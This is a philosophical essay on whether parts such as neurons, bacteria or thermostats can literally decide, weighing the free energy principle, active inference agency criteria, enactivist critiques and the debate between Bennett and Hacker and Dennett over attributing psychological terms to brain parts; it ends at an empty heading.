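Effort and stakes do not distinguish the shopper from the molecule. If the shopper takes more time, so that her β rises to 3, she picks the better cake about 95 per cent of the time. Cooling the molecule to a third of its original temperature has the same effect on how often it is in the lower-energy state. Doubling the difference in value between the cakes corresponds to doubling the energy gap.

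The process that produces the odds is a better place to look. In the usual picture, an energy barrier separates the molecule's two shapes, and random knocks from its surroundings occasionally carry it over. How readily it leaves a shape depends on how far the barrier rises above that shape's energy. The climb is smaller from the higher-energy shape, so the molecule leaves that shape 2.72 times as readily as the other. The energy of the shape on the other side doesn't affect when it leaves, provided the barrier stays the same. The two energies are combined only in the statistics, when someone adds up the time spent in each shape.

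The shopper might reach the same odds by considering one of the cakes at random. If it is the better one, she takes it. If it is the worse one, she takes it with probability 0.368 and otherwise starts again. She again ends up with the better cake with probability 0.731, but this time each purchase depends partly on a comparison, because she judges the cake in front of her against the best on offer. Her choice also ends the process, whereas the molecule keeps changing shape indefinitely.

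She does all this without calculating a free energy. Gottwald and Braun point out that it is easy to design a process that makes no use of free energy but whose results look like an optimal trade-off. They also warn of a regress if choosers must first work out the optimal trade-off, because that would take effort of its own, which would call for another trade-off, and so on. They suggest treating the trade-off as an outside observer's description. If that is right, minimising free energy doesn't make even the shopper a chooser. It describes the odds that her way of choosing produces, so the fact that it also describes a neuron is no evidence that the neuron has a way of choosing.

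Another difference is that the shopper can be misinformed. If someone swaps the labels on the cakes, she will pick the worse one 73 per cent of the time, because her choice depends on information that is now wrong. The molecule can't be misinformed, because it responds to its actual energies. *E. coli* is more like the shopper in this respect, since it swims towards D-fucose, which it can't eat.

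The capacity to be misinformed can't be all there is to choosing. A lit match under a thermostat makes it misread the temperature of the room, and few people would say that a thermostat decides much. But this capacity gives an investigator something definite to look for in a neuron or a protein, which the free energy formula does not.

### What "as if" leaves open

A defender of the argument could reply that variational free energy measures how good a belief is, so a component that minimises it must have beliefs, which the molecule lacks. This reply works only if the belief belongs to the component and isn't just a convenient way for a scientist to describe the component.

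Friston usually says that a system behaves "as if" it were inferring the causes of its sensations. In his short essay *The Physics of 'As If'*, he explains that the phrase refers to a mathematical equivalence open to several interpretations. He starts from the joke about a physicist who can solve a dairy farmer's problem, but only for spherical cows in a vacuum. He thinks the free energy principle fares better. An astronomer can treat the moon as a sphere with a position and a velocity and describe its motion exactly at that scale, though someone landing there would need to know about the craters. Friston argues that inference can likewise be an exact description of neuronal dynamics at a suitable scale. The scale he has in mind is that of populations of neurons, so the essay offers little support for attributing beliefs to a single neuron.

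*Response to Karl Friston*, published on the same website, credits the principle with less exactness. It compares the principle to Galileo's law that a ball rolling down one slope will climb another to the height at which it started. The law holds in an idealised model with a perfectly smooth track and no air, and the response does not treat this as a flaw.

Even an exact description of a component as minimising free energy would not settle whether it chooses anything. The description of the molecule as a hurried shopper is also exact, although the molecule isn't shopping.

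Piekarski borrows a distinction from Simon McGregor. Anything that has a property also behaves as if it had it, although people often say "as if" to imply that the property is missing. A thermostat regulates temperature as if it had a goal. An eagle also pursues its prey as if it had a goal, perhaps because it does have one. Saying that a component behaves as if it had beliefs therefore leaves open whether it has any.

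Piekarski's own position lies between these. He holds that some systems contain a causal mechanism that one can describe approximately as minimising variational free energy. He also mentions Peter Kuhn's distinction between systems that merely minimise free energy and systems that use its gradients, meaning the directions in which it falls. Piekarski finds it reasonable to say that the human brain uses them. Whether a given component does so depends on how it works inside, so someone has to examine it to find out.

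### Blankets in models and boundaries in the world

The same ambiguity affects Markov blankets. *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues, 2022) traces the idea to Pearl's work on reasoning with probabilities and adapts one of his examples. A burglar or the neighbour's cat can cause movement in a house, and either movement or a power surge can set off the alarm. In a model of this situation, the Markov blanket of "movement" consists of the variables burglar, cat, alarm and power surge. Once their values are known, the rest of the model, such as whether a neighbour telephones, gives no further information about whether something moved, but they do not surround anything. A modeller who left out the cat would get a different blanket for the same house.

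Bruineberg and colleagues call this a Pearl blanket. They use "Friston blanket" for a real boundary between an organism and its environment, the sense often intended in the free energy literature, and argue that many authors conflate the two. They also separate two research programmes. In "inference with a model", a scientist uses the model to learn about a system. In "inference within a model", one part of the system is supposed to make inferences about the rest. Only the second could show where a mind or an agent ends, and they argue that it needs philosophical premises that the mathematics can't supply.

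This seems right, and it matters for components because their boundaries are easy to draw. A scientist may draw a Markov blanket around a neuron, a synapse or a patch of membrane and make good predictions in each case. This success shows that the scientist can use the model to infer things, but it takes a further argument to show that the patch of membrane infers anything.

In a commentary on the paper, *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022) agreed that it is dangerous to draw conclusions about the world from a blanket that is only a tool, but they saw a continuum of readings where Bruineberg and colleagues saw a sharp divide. Another commentary, *There is no “inference within a model”*, argued that the second programme has no viable development, and that neither kind of blanket can settle whether a mind extends beyond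 the body. A continuum may well be the better picture, but anyone who says that a neuron decides would still need to justify a reading near the realist end.

### Have the critics confused the map with the territory?

Critics accuse Friston and his collaborators of committing a map–territory fallacy by mistaking features of a scientific model for features of the thing it represents. *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy* (Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston, 2022, revised 2025) replies with two main arguments that this accusation is itself a fallacy.

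The theory distinguishes between two models. The scientist has a model of the whole system, including the component and its surroundings. Within that model, the component's internal states carry statistical information about the outside, so they behave like a map. The scientist can therefore, without confusion, call the first model a map of something map-like. Ramstead and colleagues add that they need not assume that the component "is literally performing inference", although they note that others have defended this stronger claim.

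The reply answers the charge of confusion, but it relies on a very weak notion of inference. Ramstead and colleagues suggest that "estimator" might be a better word than "belief", and they count a system as an estimator when its states track the statistics of something else. They also stress that a Markov blanket has two sides, and conclude that "the environment of a particle is also an agent that models the particle". On this usage, the sugar solution infers the state of the bacterium just as the bacterium infers the state of the solution. If inference of this kind were enough for deciding, the solution would be making decisions about the bacterium, so it is more sensible to conclude that such inference is not enough.

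The other argument is that free energy models are the best possible ones. Ramstead and colleagues show that minimising free energy is equivalent to the principle of maximum entropy, under which a modeller chooses the probabilities that fit what is known and assume as little else as possible. They conclude that a free energy model is optimal given the modeller's knowledge, and that the distinction between the map (the model) and the territory (the system it describes) therefore becomes less clear.

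Even if the best available model of a neuron uses words like "belief", it does not follow that the neuron has beliefs. Gottwald and Braun explain maximum entropy with dice whose average score is 2, when fair dice would average 3.5. If we know only that the average is 2, the principle assigns a probability of about 0.48 to rolling a one and about 0.02 to rolling a six. That may be the best guess anyone could make, but the dice are not guessing. Similarly, the model of the neuron might use words like "belief" because of what the modeller knows and wants to predict. Whether the success of a shared model could make such words literally true is a separate question, and answering it requires a theory of what the words mean.

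### The opposite mistake

It would be just as hasty to conclude that talk of inference in components must be a fiction. In *The Literalist Fallacy & the Free Energy Principle*, Kirchhoff, Kiverstein and Robertson criticise philosophers who draw this conclusion. On their reconstruction, these philosophers argue that scientific realism, the view that science aims at true descriptions of the world, requires models to be literally true. Because models simplify and distort their subjects, they are not literally true, so the philosophers conclude that realism about models is false and that models are merely instruments for prediction.

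Kirchhoff and colleagues argue that realists don't need models to be literally true. Models can be approximately or partly true, or become more accurate as scientists remove the simplifications. Galileo's work included both real projectiles and fictional frictionless planes, and the projectiles are no less real because the planes are fictional. Variational free energy is a similar simplification, since it replaces a surprisal that is hard to calculate with an upper bound that is easier to calculate. Kirchhoff and colleagues think Bruineberg and colleagues commit the "literalist fallacy" of inferring from such simplifications that nothing in the models is true of organisms.

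Kirchhoff and colleagues are right that the inference fails, but this only keeps realism possible, without showing which parts of a free energy model to be realistic about. In a model of a neuron, the firing rate is like the projectile, because we can measure it independently. The "belief" could turn out to be like the projectile or like the frictionless plane. Kirchhoff and colleagues say that the principle becomes a model of a particular target only when a more specific theory describes how the target might carry it out. With such a theory, evidence could start to show whether anything in the neuron plays the role of a belief.

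### If the principle is a tautology

Some critics think these debates give the free energy principle too much credit, because it is an unfalsifiable tautology. It applies by definition to anything that keeps itself intact, so whatever follows from the principle already follows from the fact that the thing keeps itself intact. On this view, we can't conclude from the principle that bacteria learn about their environment, since a very simple organism in a perfectly uniform environment would satisfy it and might learn nothing. Nor does it help to say that a thermostat "predicts" a constant temperature. An engineer who wants to know what will happen if the switch sticks, or if two thermostats control one heater, will do better to think of it as a feedback device. Calling what a thermostat does prediction also hides how it differs from a weather-forecasting computer, which produces a signal now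 that is meant to match a later one, and whose operators revise the model when it doesn't.

Defenders reply that a piece of mathematics shouldn't be criticised for being unfalsifiable. Nobody can falsify Hamiltonian mechanics, a general way of writing the laws of motion, yet physicists find it indispensable. They say the testable claims belong to active inference and to particular models built with it, while the principle is useful because it gives scientists one language for very different systems. Treating a thermostat as an active inference system may be unhelpful, but it isn't false, because the feedback description is a special case of the active inference description. Some defenders also cite an experiment in which neurons in a dish seemed to learn a video game, though this could be evidence only for active inference, not for the principle.

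Both sides accept that the free energy principle alone does not specify how a particular system works, but they disagree about whether it is useful. The critics' examples are persuasive for thermostats, where a simpler theory already exists, but less decisive for systems that nobody yet understands well, where a common language might lead researchers to try models they otherwise would not.

If the free energy principle holds for everything that keeps a boundary, it holds for components that decide and for components that don't, so a neuron's conformity to it is not evidence for or against the neuron deciding anything. Even a regulated protein concentration conforms to it, though it has no options to compare. A specific model of a neuron, by contrast, can be wrong. It might predict, for instance, that the neuron will respond to a misleading input as though the usual cause were present, or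 that the neuron's response to one input will change with the value of an alternative. An experimenter could test both predictions.

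## Which free energy minimisers count as agents on the theory itself?

Free energy theorists know that their principle covers far too much to define agency. They apply it to two pendulum clocks hanging from the same beam, and none of them thinks the clocks decide anything. Most therefore look for a further condition that separates agents from everything else that keeps a boundary. The proposed conditions all include people and exclude clocks, but they differ on bacteria and leave it unclear whether neurons count as agents.

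### Inert, active and noisy particles

The most detailed classification comes from the paper in which Friston and colleagues reformulated the principle in terms of whole histories. They classify particles, as they call things with a boundary, by three distinctions:

| Question | If no | If yes |
|---|---|---|
| Does the particle have active states? | inert | active |
| Is the noise in the particle's own states negligible? | dissipative | conservative |
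| Do its active states reach its internal states only through its senses? | ordinary | strange |

The types are nested. Only active particles can be conservative, and only conservative particles can be strange.

Nothing inside an inert particle affects its boundary, so the inside can't be observed from outside. One can still write equations in which the inside tracks the outside, much as a navigation program tracks a ship from noisy readings, but nobody outside could check them. Friston and colleagues give the interior of a black hole as an example. They conclude that claims about minds can only concern active particles, and that the theory therefore avoids panpsychism, the view that everything has a mind of some sort.

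The condition excludes less than they suggest. An active state is any boundary variable that responds to the inside and doesn't respond directly to the outside, and it need not move anything. For example, we can treat the outermost layer of a rock lying in the sun as sensory and the layer just beneath it as active. The air heats or cools the outermost layer, and the layer beneath exchanges heat only with the outermost layer and the interior. The definition allows all these influences, so if the rock is a particle at all, it is an active one. Any reason to reject this way of dividing the rock would have to come from outside the definition.

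### Why size matters

A particle is conservative if its own states fluctuate so little at random that it follows its most probable path. Large things tend to be conservative because independent fluctuations average out. If molecules arrive at a surface independently, at an average of 100 per second, the count usually varies by about 10, or 10 per cent. At a million per second, it varies by about 1,000, or 0.1 per cent. Friston and colleagues suggest that all macroscopic particles are arguably conservative for this reason.

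Without noise, the history of a particle's sensory states determines its actions. An observer who knows that history therefore learns nothing more about the outside by watching those actions. Under this condition, the central result about internal states extends to active states, so both the internal states and the actions of a conservative particle seem to minimise variational free energy.

The smallest subunits meet this standard poorly. An ion channel, a protein that forms a pore in a neuron's membrane, opens and closes largely at random, so it is dissipative. A patch of membrane with many thousands of channels is much more predictable because the noise averages out. Scale therefore matters in the theory. But this kind of predictability has little to do with agency, since a boulder is more predictable than a mouse and less of an agent.

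*E. coli* is hard to classify because its motors switch direction at partly random moments even when the sugar level is steady, so two cells with identical sensory histories will tumble at different times. Friston and colleagues also allow the most probable path to represent the average over many repetitions. On that reading, the average bacterium is conservative, although no individual bacterium is.

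### Expected free energy

Variational free energy scores a belief against an observation that has already arrived. To choose between actions, a system needs a score for observations that have not arrived yet. The theory's score is expected free energy:

expected free energy = expected cost − expected information gain.

An action's expected free energy is the average surprisal of the observations it might bring, minus the average information gain from them. Surprisal measures how improbable an observation is, given the observations that the system usually makes or prefers. Information gain measures how far an observation would shift the system's belief about the hidden state of the world, as a Kullback–Leibler divergence. The best action has the lowest expected free energy.

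Suppose an antelope's preferences assign a probability of 0.9 to finding water and 0.1 to finding none. Finding water then has a surprisal of −ln 0.9 = 0.105, and finding none has a surprisal of −ln 0.1 = 2.303. A familiar waterhole has water on 60 per cent of visits, at random. A new waterhole is either always full or always dry, and the antelope considers these equally likely.

| | Expected cost | Expected information gain | Expected free energy |
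|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar waterhole | 0.984 | 0 | 0.984 |
| New waterhole | 1.204 | 0.693 | 0.511 |

The antelope is less likely to drink at the new waterhole today, but that waterhole has the better score because one visit will show whether it is full. If it is dry, its score rises to 2.303 and the antelope should go back to the familiar waterhole. If it is full, its score falls to 0.105 and the antelope has no reason to leave. The same formula therefore produces exploration until the antelope knows whether the new waterhole is full, and exploitation after that.

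The total is also the sum of risk and ambiguity. Risk is how far the observations an action would bring diverge from the preferred ones, and ambiguity is how uncertain the observations would remain even if the system knew the hidden state. The familiar waterhole has a risk of 0.311 and an ambiguity of 0.673. The new one has a risk of 0.511 and no ambiguity, because its hidden state determines what the antelope will find.

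Expected free energy can be used to describe a system's behaviour, or by the system itself to compare its options, and these two uses are easy to confuse. Friston and colleagues prove that, for a conservative particle, the surprisal of any course of action and internal change equals its expected free energy. When the particle behaves in the most likely way, it therefore looks as if it is seeking preferred sensations and information. This equality redescribes how probable the behaviour is, and it holds for the sunlit rock if the rock is an active particle. The antelope in the example, by contrast, has to score both waterholes before it sets out. Only a system that does something like this behaves as it does because of how its options compare.

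### Strange particles

In a strange particle, the active states do not directly influence the internal states. They affect the internal states only through the sensory states, so the particle's own actions are hidden causes of sensation, like anything in the environment. The argument that assigned the most likely internal path a belief about the outside now assigns it a joint belief about the outside and the particle's actions, so the particle looks as if it infers what it is doing.

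Friston and colleagues illustrate this with a fish. Someone watching it would say that it searches for food. On their account, the fish believes only that it is carried through the water and that, by good fortune, this brings food to its mouth. Its movements make this belief true. They also describe a simulated arm whose internal states predict that a fingertip will be drawn to one point after another. The joints move to fulfil these predictions, and the finger produces something like handwriting. One of the internal states responded to downward strokes but not to upward ones, both when the simulation "wrote" and when it received only the sight of the same movement, as if someone else were writing.

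These examples suggest that "agent" is a generous word for a strange particle. It infers which movements occur without representing itself as their author, and Friston and colleagues say that recognising one's own agency would take a deeper kind of model, with beliefs about the uncertainty of other beliefs. The condition is also easy to satisfy. An electronic thermostat switches a heater and detects the result only through the temperature of the room, so its actions reach its internal states through its sensor. Its circuits are also large enough for noise to be negligible, which makes it a strange particle. A single bacterium also detects the effect of a tumble mainly through a sensed change, in sugar, but its motors are too noisy for it to be strange, so the classification, taken literally, places it below a thermostat.

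Whether the neuron is ordinary or strange depends on what counts as its action. An electrical spike travels out along the neuron's output fibre, but in many neurons it also spreads back into the branches that receive inputs. If the spike counts as an action, it affects the inside of the neuron directly, so the neuron is ordinary. If only the release of chemicals at the far end of the fibre counts, the neuron may be strange, at least on average.

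Friston and colleagues accept that behaviour based on inference "can be so elemental as to be trivial", and give the thermostat as their example. They add that whether a particle has strong or weak sentience depends partly on how another particle, such as a person, makes sense of it. Strangeness therefore works better as a description of a certain kind of feedback than as a test for agents.

### Reactive, sentient and intentional behaviour

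The following year, Friston, Salvatori and colleagues (2023) drew a stricter division in *Active Inference and Intentional Behaviour*, classifying behaviour by the kind of model that produces it. Reactive behaviour corrects a deviation or follows a fixed rule from situation to action, without predicting what the action will lead to. Sentient behaviour depends on a model of the sensory consequences of different actions. Intentional behaviour also depends on a particular end state the system must reach. "Sentient" is a technical term here, and the paper leaves open whether it has anything to do with feeling.

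In the sentient case, the probability of each action is proportional to e^(−G), where G is the action's expected free energy. The antelope would therefore try the new waterhole about 62 per cent of the time. In the intentional case, the probability is proportional to e^(−G−H), where H is a penalty for moves that would leave the system unable to reach its goal in the time available.

The system finds the penalty by planning backwards. Imagine a mouse in room A whose nest is in room N. Room B is next to the nest and smells of it, but its only door leads back to A. Room C is further from the nest but leads to D, which opens into N. A mouse that considers only how its next room will smell goes to B. Backward planning starts from N and marks the rooms from which the mouse could reach it in one move (D), then two (C), then three (A). Since the mouse is three moves away, its next room must be at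 most two moves from the nest, which rules out B. Each step needs only a yes or no for each room, so the method takes little computation even when the goal is many moves away.

Friston and colleagues compared simulated systems with and without an intended end state. They set 100 problems on a version of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with four balls, three towers and 360 possible arrangements, and allowed 12 moves for each problem. Both systems looked only one move ahead. The system with an intended end state solved all 100 problems, while the other solved none that needed more than four moves.

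They also simulated the video game Pong, in which a paddle has to return a bouncing ball. The system had to learn how its input depended on the ball and paddle, and each miss brought a burst of random input. It learned that misses made its input unpredictable and started to avoid them. After about a minute of simulated play on a small court, it began to manage short rallies, the longest of seven returns. On a wider court its best rally was four, because it could avoid a miss only when one was imminent. When the researchers made hitting the ball its intended state, it played fluently on the wider court within about three minutes.

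On this classification, a thermostat is reactive, insects may be sentient, and mammals may be intentional. Based on their simulations, Friston and colleagues also suggested that networks of cultured neurons are sentient but not intentional. The published version, *Active Inference and Intentional Behavior*, which appeared in *Neural Computation* in 2025, keeps the three kinds but describes the cultures more cautiously. Its abstract states that the cultures "modulated activity to improve gameplay", whereas the preprint described them as learning to play spontaneously.

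The line between reactive and sentient behaviour matters most to whether a system decides, because a system that behaves sentiently chooses an action by comparing the alternatives. A goal lets it compare them further ahead, but it can make the comparison without one. The third category, intentional behaviour, is oddly narrow. According to the 2023 paper, a baby by definition could not act intentionally, because it lacks a precise model of the hidden states of the world. A baby reaching for a bottle surely intends something, so the definition seems to describe one efficient method of planning rather than intention in general.

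### How far ahead must a model reach?

Friston (2018), in *Am I Self-Conscious?*, had already proposed a similar criterion, which he called temporal thickness. The consequences of an action come after it, so a system that infers them must have a model that extends into the future. He contrasted a virus with a vegan. Viruses adapt because some variants survive and others do not, whereas a vegan can simulate several futures and select one, so the selection happens within a single system. Like the virus, natural selection fails the test because it reduces surprise without comparing alternative futures. Friston was writing about consciousness, but he also proposed calling systems with temporally thick models "agents".

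He then argued that such systems must select the actions with the least expected surprise, since a system that did otherwise could not exist. But a system that does otherwise can exist for a while, as a moth does before it flies into a candle. The argument shows at most that things that last do not usually act in ways that destroy them, and a thing can avoid destroying itself without comparing anything.

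The location of the selection is more useful than the length of the forecast. Corcoran, Pezzulo and Hohwy (2020), in *From allostatic agents to counterfactual cognisers*, show why by describing three increasingly complex models. Their simplest creature is a stripped-down *E. coli* that expects its receptors to be full of nutrient. When they aren't, there is a prediction error. The creature compares the present error with the previous one, keeps swimming if the error has shrunk, and tumbles if it has grown. It has no picture of where either policy would lead. Because it cannot put a reading in the context of a longer trend, a trivial dip in the sugar may make it tumble out of a good stream. (Real *E. coli* smooths its readings over a few seconds, but that is still a memory and not a forecast.)

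The second model also contains slow processes that set the context for fast ones, such as an internal clock that tracks day and night. These processes let a creature prepare for what is coming without choosing to. A horse grows its winter coat as the days shorten, but Corcoran and colleagues do not consider this a strategic decision. Only the third model represents what would happen under different courses of action. Corcoran and colleagues reserve the word "cognition" for creatures with this kind of model. Such creatures can detach themselves from the present and consider possibilities that may never occur.

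Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues (2018), in *The Markov blankets of life*, seem to draw the same distinction but place the bacterium on the other side of it. In their example of the pendulum clocks, the beam carries each pendulum's influence to the other, so it serves as a Markov blanket, and once the pendulums swing in step, the state of one is a good guide to the state of the other. Kirchhoff and colleagues call this mere active inference. Adaptive active inference requires a system to model the future and select actions by their expected free energy. Pendulums capable of this would jump from beam to beam, looking for tiny movements that revealed another pendulum. An animal shows the same capacity when it keeps away from the bank of a fast river without having to fall in first.

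They hold that all living things have this capacity, because keeping internal conditions within bounds in a changing world requires being able to select among options. Corcoran and colleagues' simplest creature is a counterexample to that inference. It keeps itself fed in a patchy environment by comparing two successive errors, without predicting the result of running or tumbling, so the river example suits a deer much better than a bacterium.

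Beni and Friston (2024), in *Carving teleology at its joints*, side with Corcoran and colleagues on this point. They use temporal depth to separate the goals of people and other animals from the apparent goals of the weather, evolution and single cells. They argue against the biologist Michael Levin, who describes goal-directedness as a continuum from cells through tissues to whole organisms. Chris Fields, who has worked with both Levin and Friston, takes a view similar to Levin's. Friston and colleagues credit him with saying that the principle "dissolves the bright lines between physics, biology and psychology".

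Beni and Friston disagree with Levin less than it first appears. They too write that there is "agency and teleonomy all the way down", teleonomy being goal-directedness that needs no conscious purpose, and they say they are not calling the simpler kinds counterfeit. They want a measure that separates the kinds. Depth is a matter of degree, since a model may reach a second ahead or a decade, and any cutoff in seconds would be arbitrary. But comparing two alternatives is definitely different from comparing none. A continuum of foresight can therefore begin at a fairly sharp step, and one can accept the continuum without placing a thermostat on it.

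### A rock, a thermostat, a bacterium and a neuron

Which of the four things count as agents varies considerably with the criterion. The theorists themselves made some of these judgements, such as that the thermostat's behaviour is reactive and that single cells lack temporal thickness. The rest follow from applying the definitions.

| Criterion | Rock | Thermostat | *E. coli* | Neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
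| Active particle | yes, if divided into layers | yes | yes | yes |
| Conservative particle | yes | yes | only on average | only on average |
| Strange particle | no | yes | only on average | depends on what counts as its action |
| Adaptive active inference | no | no | yes | yes, as a living thing |
| Sentient behaviour | no | no | no | not established |
| Temporal thickness | no | no | no | no, as a single cell |
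| Counterfactual inference | no | no | no | not established |
| Intentional behaviour | no | no | no | not established |
| Place on a continuum | lowest | low | higher | higher |

The criteria based on wiring and noise count the thermostat as an agent, and those based on planning exclude the bacterium. Only adaptive active inference separates the two living things from the other two, and it relies on the doubtful claim that everything alive must plan.

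The entries for the neuron are less certain because the theorists say little about single neurons. Beni and Friston's conclusion is about cells in general, and a neuron could in principle contain a model of what would happen if it fired and if it did not. Showing that one does would require evidence about its mechanism. A network's behaviour is weak evidence that its neurons contain such models, because a network can compare options that none of its neurons represents.

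### Can the principle tell a stable object from an organism?

Enactivists, who hold that minds grow out of the activity by which living things sustain themselves, think an account of agency should start with self-production rather than with any of these criteria. The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela called self-production autopoiesis. For example, a cell's metabolism makes its membrane, which keeps the metabolism from dispersing. More generally, a system has operational closure if its processes form a network in which they depend on one another to keep going.

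Free energy theorists once presented this as their own view. Kirchhoff and colleagues wrote that a Markov blanket gives operational closure a statistical formulation, and the subtitle of *A tale of two densities* (2019) is "active inference is enactive inference". In *Laying down a forking path* (2022), Ezequiel Di Paolo, Evan Thompson and Randall Beer rejected this link between the two theories. They argued that it confuses having a Markov blanket with the way an organism distinguishes itself from its surroundings. A blanket is a pattern of statistical independence, whereas closure concerns which processes produce and sustain which others. A rock's surface may screen its interior as well as a membrane does, but no process inside the rock produces that surface.

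One of Friston's own examples shows how much the rock objection matters. In *Am I Self-Conscious?*, he illustrates lasting characteristics with a drop of oil in water, which can be measured again and again, unlike a drop of ink, which soon disperses. He also argues there that systems which keep returning to their characteristic states gather evidence for their own existence, resist disorder and are, in short, living. He remarks that an oil drop is not a very interesting process, but nothing in his derivation implies that it is not living.

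Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer also objected to the assumption of a steady state. An organism's history changes what it is sensitive to and how it can act, and on their view it can also change which variables are relevant and the laws that relate them. A tadpole that becomes a frog gains lungs and legs, which were not among its original variables. An equation with a fixed set of variables and fixed long-run probabilities seems unsuited to describing this.

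Kathryn Nave develops a related criticism in *A Drive to Survive* (2025). A rock continues to exist without doing anything, but an organism is made of material that breaks down, so it has to keep replacing that material to exist. Nave traces purpose to this instability, which a principle about how things remain stable tends to leave out.

Free energy theorists can partly answer the charge about change. The version based on paths does not assume a steady state, and it requires the laws of motion to stay the same only over the period under study, treating slower changes separately. Beck and Ramstead's algorithm can also follow a flame as the matter in it is replaced. Neither deals with the appearance of new variables or distinguishes a boundary that a system produces from one that it merely has. Friston and colleagues list the relation between autopoiesis and the building of blankets among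 the outstanding questions.

Another reply is that the principle was never supposed to pick out organisms by itself, and that planning distinguishes an agent from a rock. This answers the rock objection, since a rock has no model of alternative futures. It doesn't satisfy enactivists, who attribute agency to creatures that have needs but make no plans. They can also point to the simulated Pong player, which planned well although nothing was at stake for it, because its programmers had supplied the goal. In a comment on *AI and Agency*, an interview with Friston on the philosophy blog Brains, Wolfgang Stegemann similarly argues that the theory takes preferences as given, so it doesn't explain whose they are or where they come from.

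The enactivists are right that minimising free energy does not distinguish a self-producing thing from a merely durable one. But self-production does not amount to deciding. It may explain why sugar is good for a bacterium and why swimming after D-fucose is a mistake, which no rule for grouping molecules has explained. It does not show that the bacterium weighs running against tumbling. A neuron also rebuilds its membrane and proteins throughout its life, so it has at least some claim to needs of its own, even though it relies on the body for fuel. Those needs concern its survival and might have no bearing on what its spikes do for the animal.

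## Can "decide" be literally true of a part?

Evidence about the inside of a neuron might show whether it compares alternatives, but unless "decide" can apply to neurons at all, that wouldn't tell us whether the neuron decides. The neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker argued in *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* (2003) that it makes no sense to describe a brain, or any part of one, as thinking, knowing or deciding. On their view, "this neuron decided" is closer to "the number seven is asleep", which no experiment could confirm or refute, than to an ordinary falsehood such as "this neuron is a metre wide".

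### The mereological fallacy

Mereology is the study of parts and wholes. Bennett and Hacker say that people commit a "mereological fallacy" when they ascribe to a part of an animal something that only the whole animal can intelligibly do. Smit and Hacker explain in *Seven misconceptions about the mereological fallacy* that this is strictly a misuse of words, not an invalid argument, though it leads to invalid arguments. Aristotle had already thought it better to say that a man learns or pities with his soul than that his soul does these things.

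The argument depends on how psychological words get their meaning. Following Ludwig Wittgenstein, Bennett and Hacker hold that we learn a word like "believe" by learning what behaviour, in what circumstances, entitles us to apply it to someone, and that this behaviour partly fixes the word's meaning. *Reply to Professor Dennett and Professor Searle* (Bennett and Hacker, 2006) gives the example of a small child who sees a cat run under the sofa and goes to look for it. We can say that she thinks the cat is there. A part of her brain can't go and look for the cat, or look puzzled when the cat isn't there. Bennett and Hacker claim only that such words make sense when applied to something capable of showing that it believes or decides. They accept that people can do either without showing it, so their view is not behaviourism.

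They don't say that parts never share the properties of wholes. A leg can hurt, and a stomach digests food just as its owner does. But an aeroplane flies and its engine does not. So we have to check each verb separately, and for "decide" the test is behaviour.

This creates a difficulty for them, because some parts of animals do behave. A white blood cell crawls after a bacterium, turns when the bacterium turns, and engulfs it. An amoeba hunting in a pond does much the same. If the amoeba's movements are grounds for saying that it is searching, the white blood cell's movements seem to be grounds for saying the same of it, even though it lives in a bloodstream. Most neurons stay in place and send out spikes, which look nothing like an animal deciding, so the argument is stronger against neurons than against parts in general.

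Bennett and Hacker also allow scientists to give old words new uses. Neuroscientists could agree, for example, to call a brain "conscious" whenever its owner is conscious, though Bennett and Hacker see no benefit in doing so. By their standard, then, a scientist who defines a technical sense of "decide" for neurons is not talking nonsense. But showing that neurons decide in that sense may not answer what most people mean when they ask whether neurons decide.

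### Teams of simpler agents

The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended using psychological words for parts, arguing that this helps to explain how the whole works. But it risks a regress. Suppose someone explains how a shopper chooses between two cakes by saying that something in her head chooses. They then have to explain how that thing chooses, and if the answer is always another chooser, the explanation never ends.

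Dennett's solution, which Jerry Fodor and William Lycan also developed, allows inner agents, or homunculi ("little men"), as long as they become simpler at every step. Figdor lists the conditions in *The Fallacy of the Homuncular Fallacy*. A part's ability must be different from, and simpler than, the ability it helps explain. The same must hold for the parts of that part, and so on, until the remaining abilities require no intelligence. The homunculi are then "discharged", because machines could do their jobs.

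In the shopper's case, one sub-agent might recognise the cakes, another might recall how similar cakes tasted, and a third might compare the two values and signal which is higher. The third could consist of two groups of cells, one for each cake. Each group becomes more active the better its cake is, and suppresses the other group. Each cell adds up its inputs and fires if the total is high enough, which an electronic switch could also do.

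There is less deciding at every step, in the sense that each sub-agent can do less about the choice. The shopper can ask for a taste, change her mind or leave the shop. The sub-agent that compares values can do none of these, though it still settles between two options by comparing them. A cell that receives excitation from one side and inhibition from the other also responds to a comparison, but so does a pair of scales. Dennett called the abilities of such parts "hemi-demi-semi-proto-quasi-pseudo" and saw no need to name a step at which real deciding stops.

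Dennett's reply to Bennett and Hacker draws on this picture. He agreed that it is a mistake to attribute fully-fledged beliefs or decisions to parts of the brain. But he thought it an empirical fact that some of those parts do things "strikingly like guessing, deciding, believing, jumping to conclusions", and that the likeness justifies extending the words to them. He thought part of someone's brain can "sort of" believe that there is an open door ahead, just as a young child can sort of believe that her father is a doctor before she properly understands what a doctor is. He presented this as an application of the intentional stance, his method of predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent.

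Bennett and Hacker answered that explanations built from things that "sort of" decide will be only sort of true. This argument is weak, because it can be entirely true that a bath is fairly warm. They have a better reply about the child, who shows some of the behaviour that goes with believing her father is a doctor, such as pointing to his office when someone asks where the doctor is, whereas a brain part shows none. They also joked that brain processes resemble deciding no more closely than brains resemble oceans, which are also grey and wrinkled and have currents running through them.

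Bennett and Hacker also doubt that such talk explains anything. Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by cutting the main connection between the two halves of the brain. Afterwards, a patient may respond to a picture with the left hand without being able to say why. Some neuroscientists explain this by saying that the left hemisphere doesn't know what the right hemisphere saw. Bennett and Hacker reply that the cut and the hemispheres' different functions already explain as much as can be explained at present. They may be right about this case, but they haven't shown that describing parts as simple agents never leads to a useful hypothesis. Such a hypothesis might still be useful without being literally true.

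Dennett's view of the parts seems to have changed. According to *Desire homuncularism*, the abstract of a talk on agency and ethical standing, by 2017 he was suggesting that genuine minds need parts that have simpler forms of caring and agency. On this view, a neuron would have more agency than an electronic switch. This would not restart the regress, provided that proteins that care about nothing can explain how a neuron comes to care.

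### Figdor's literalism

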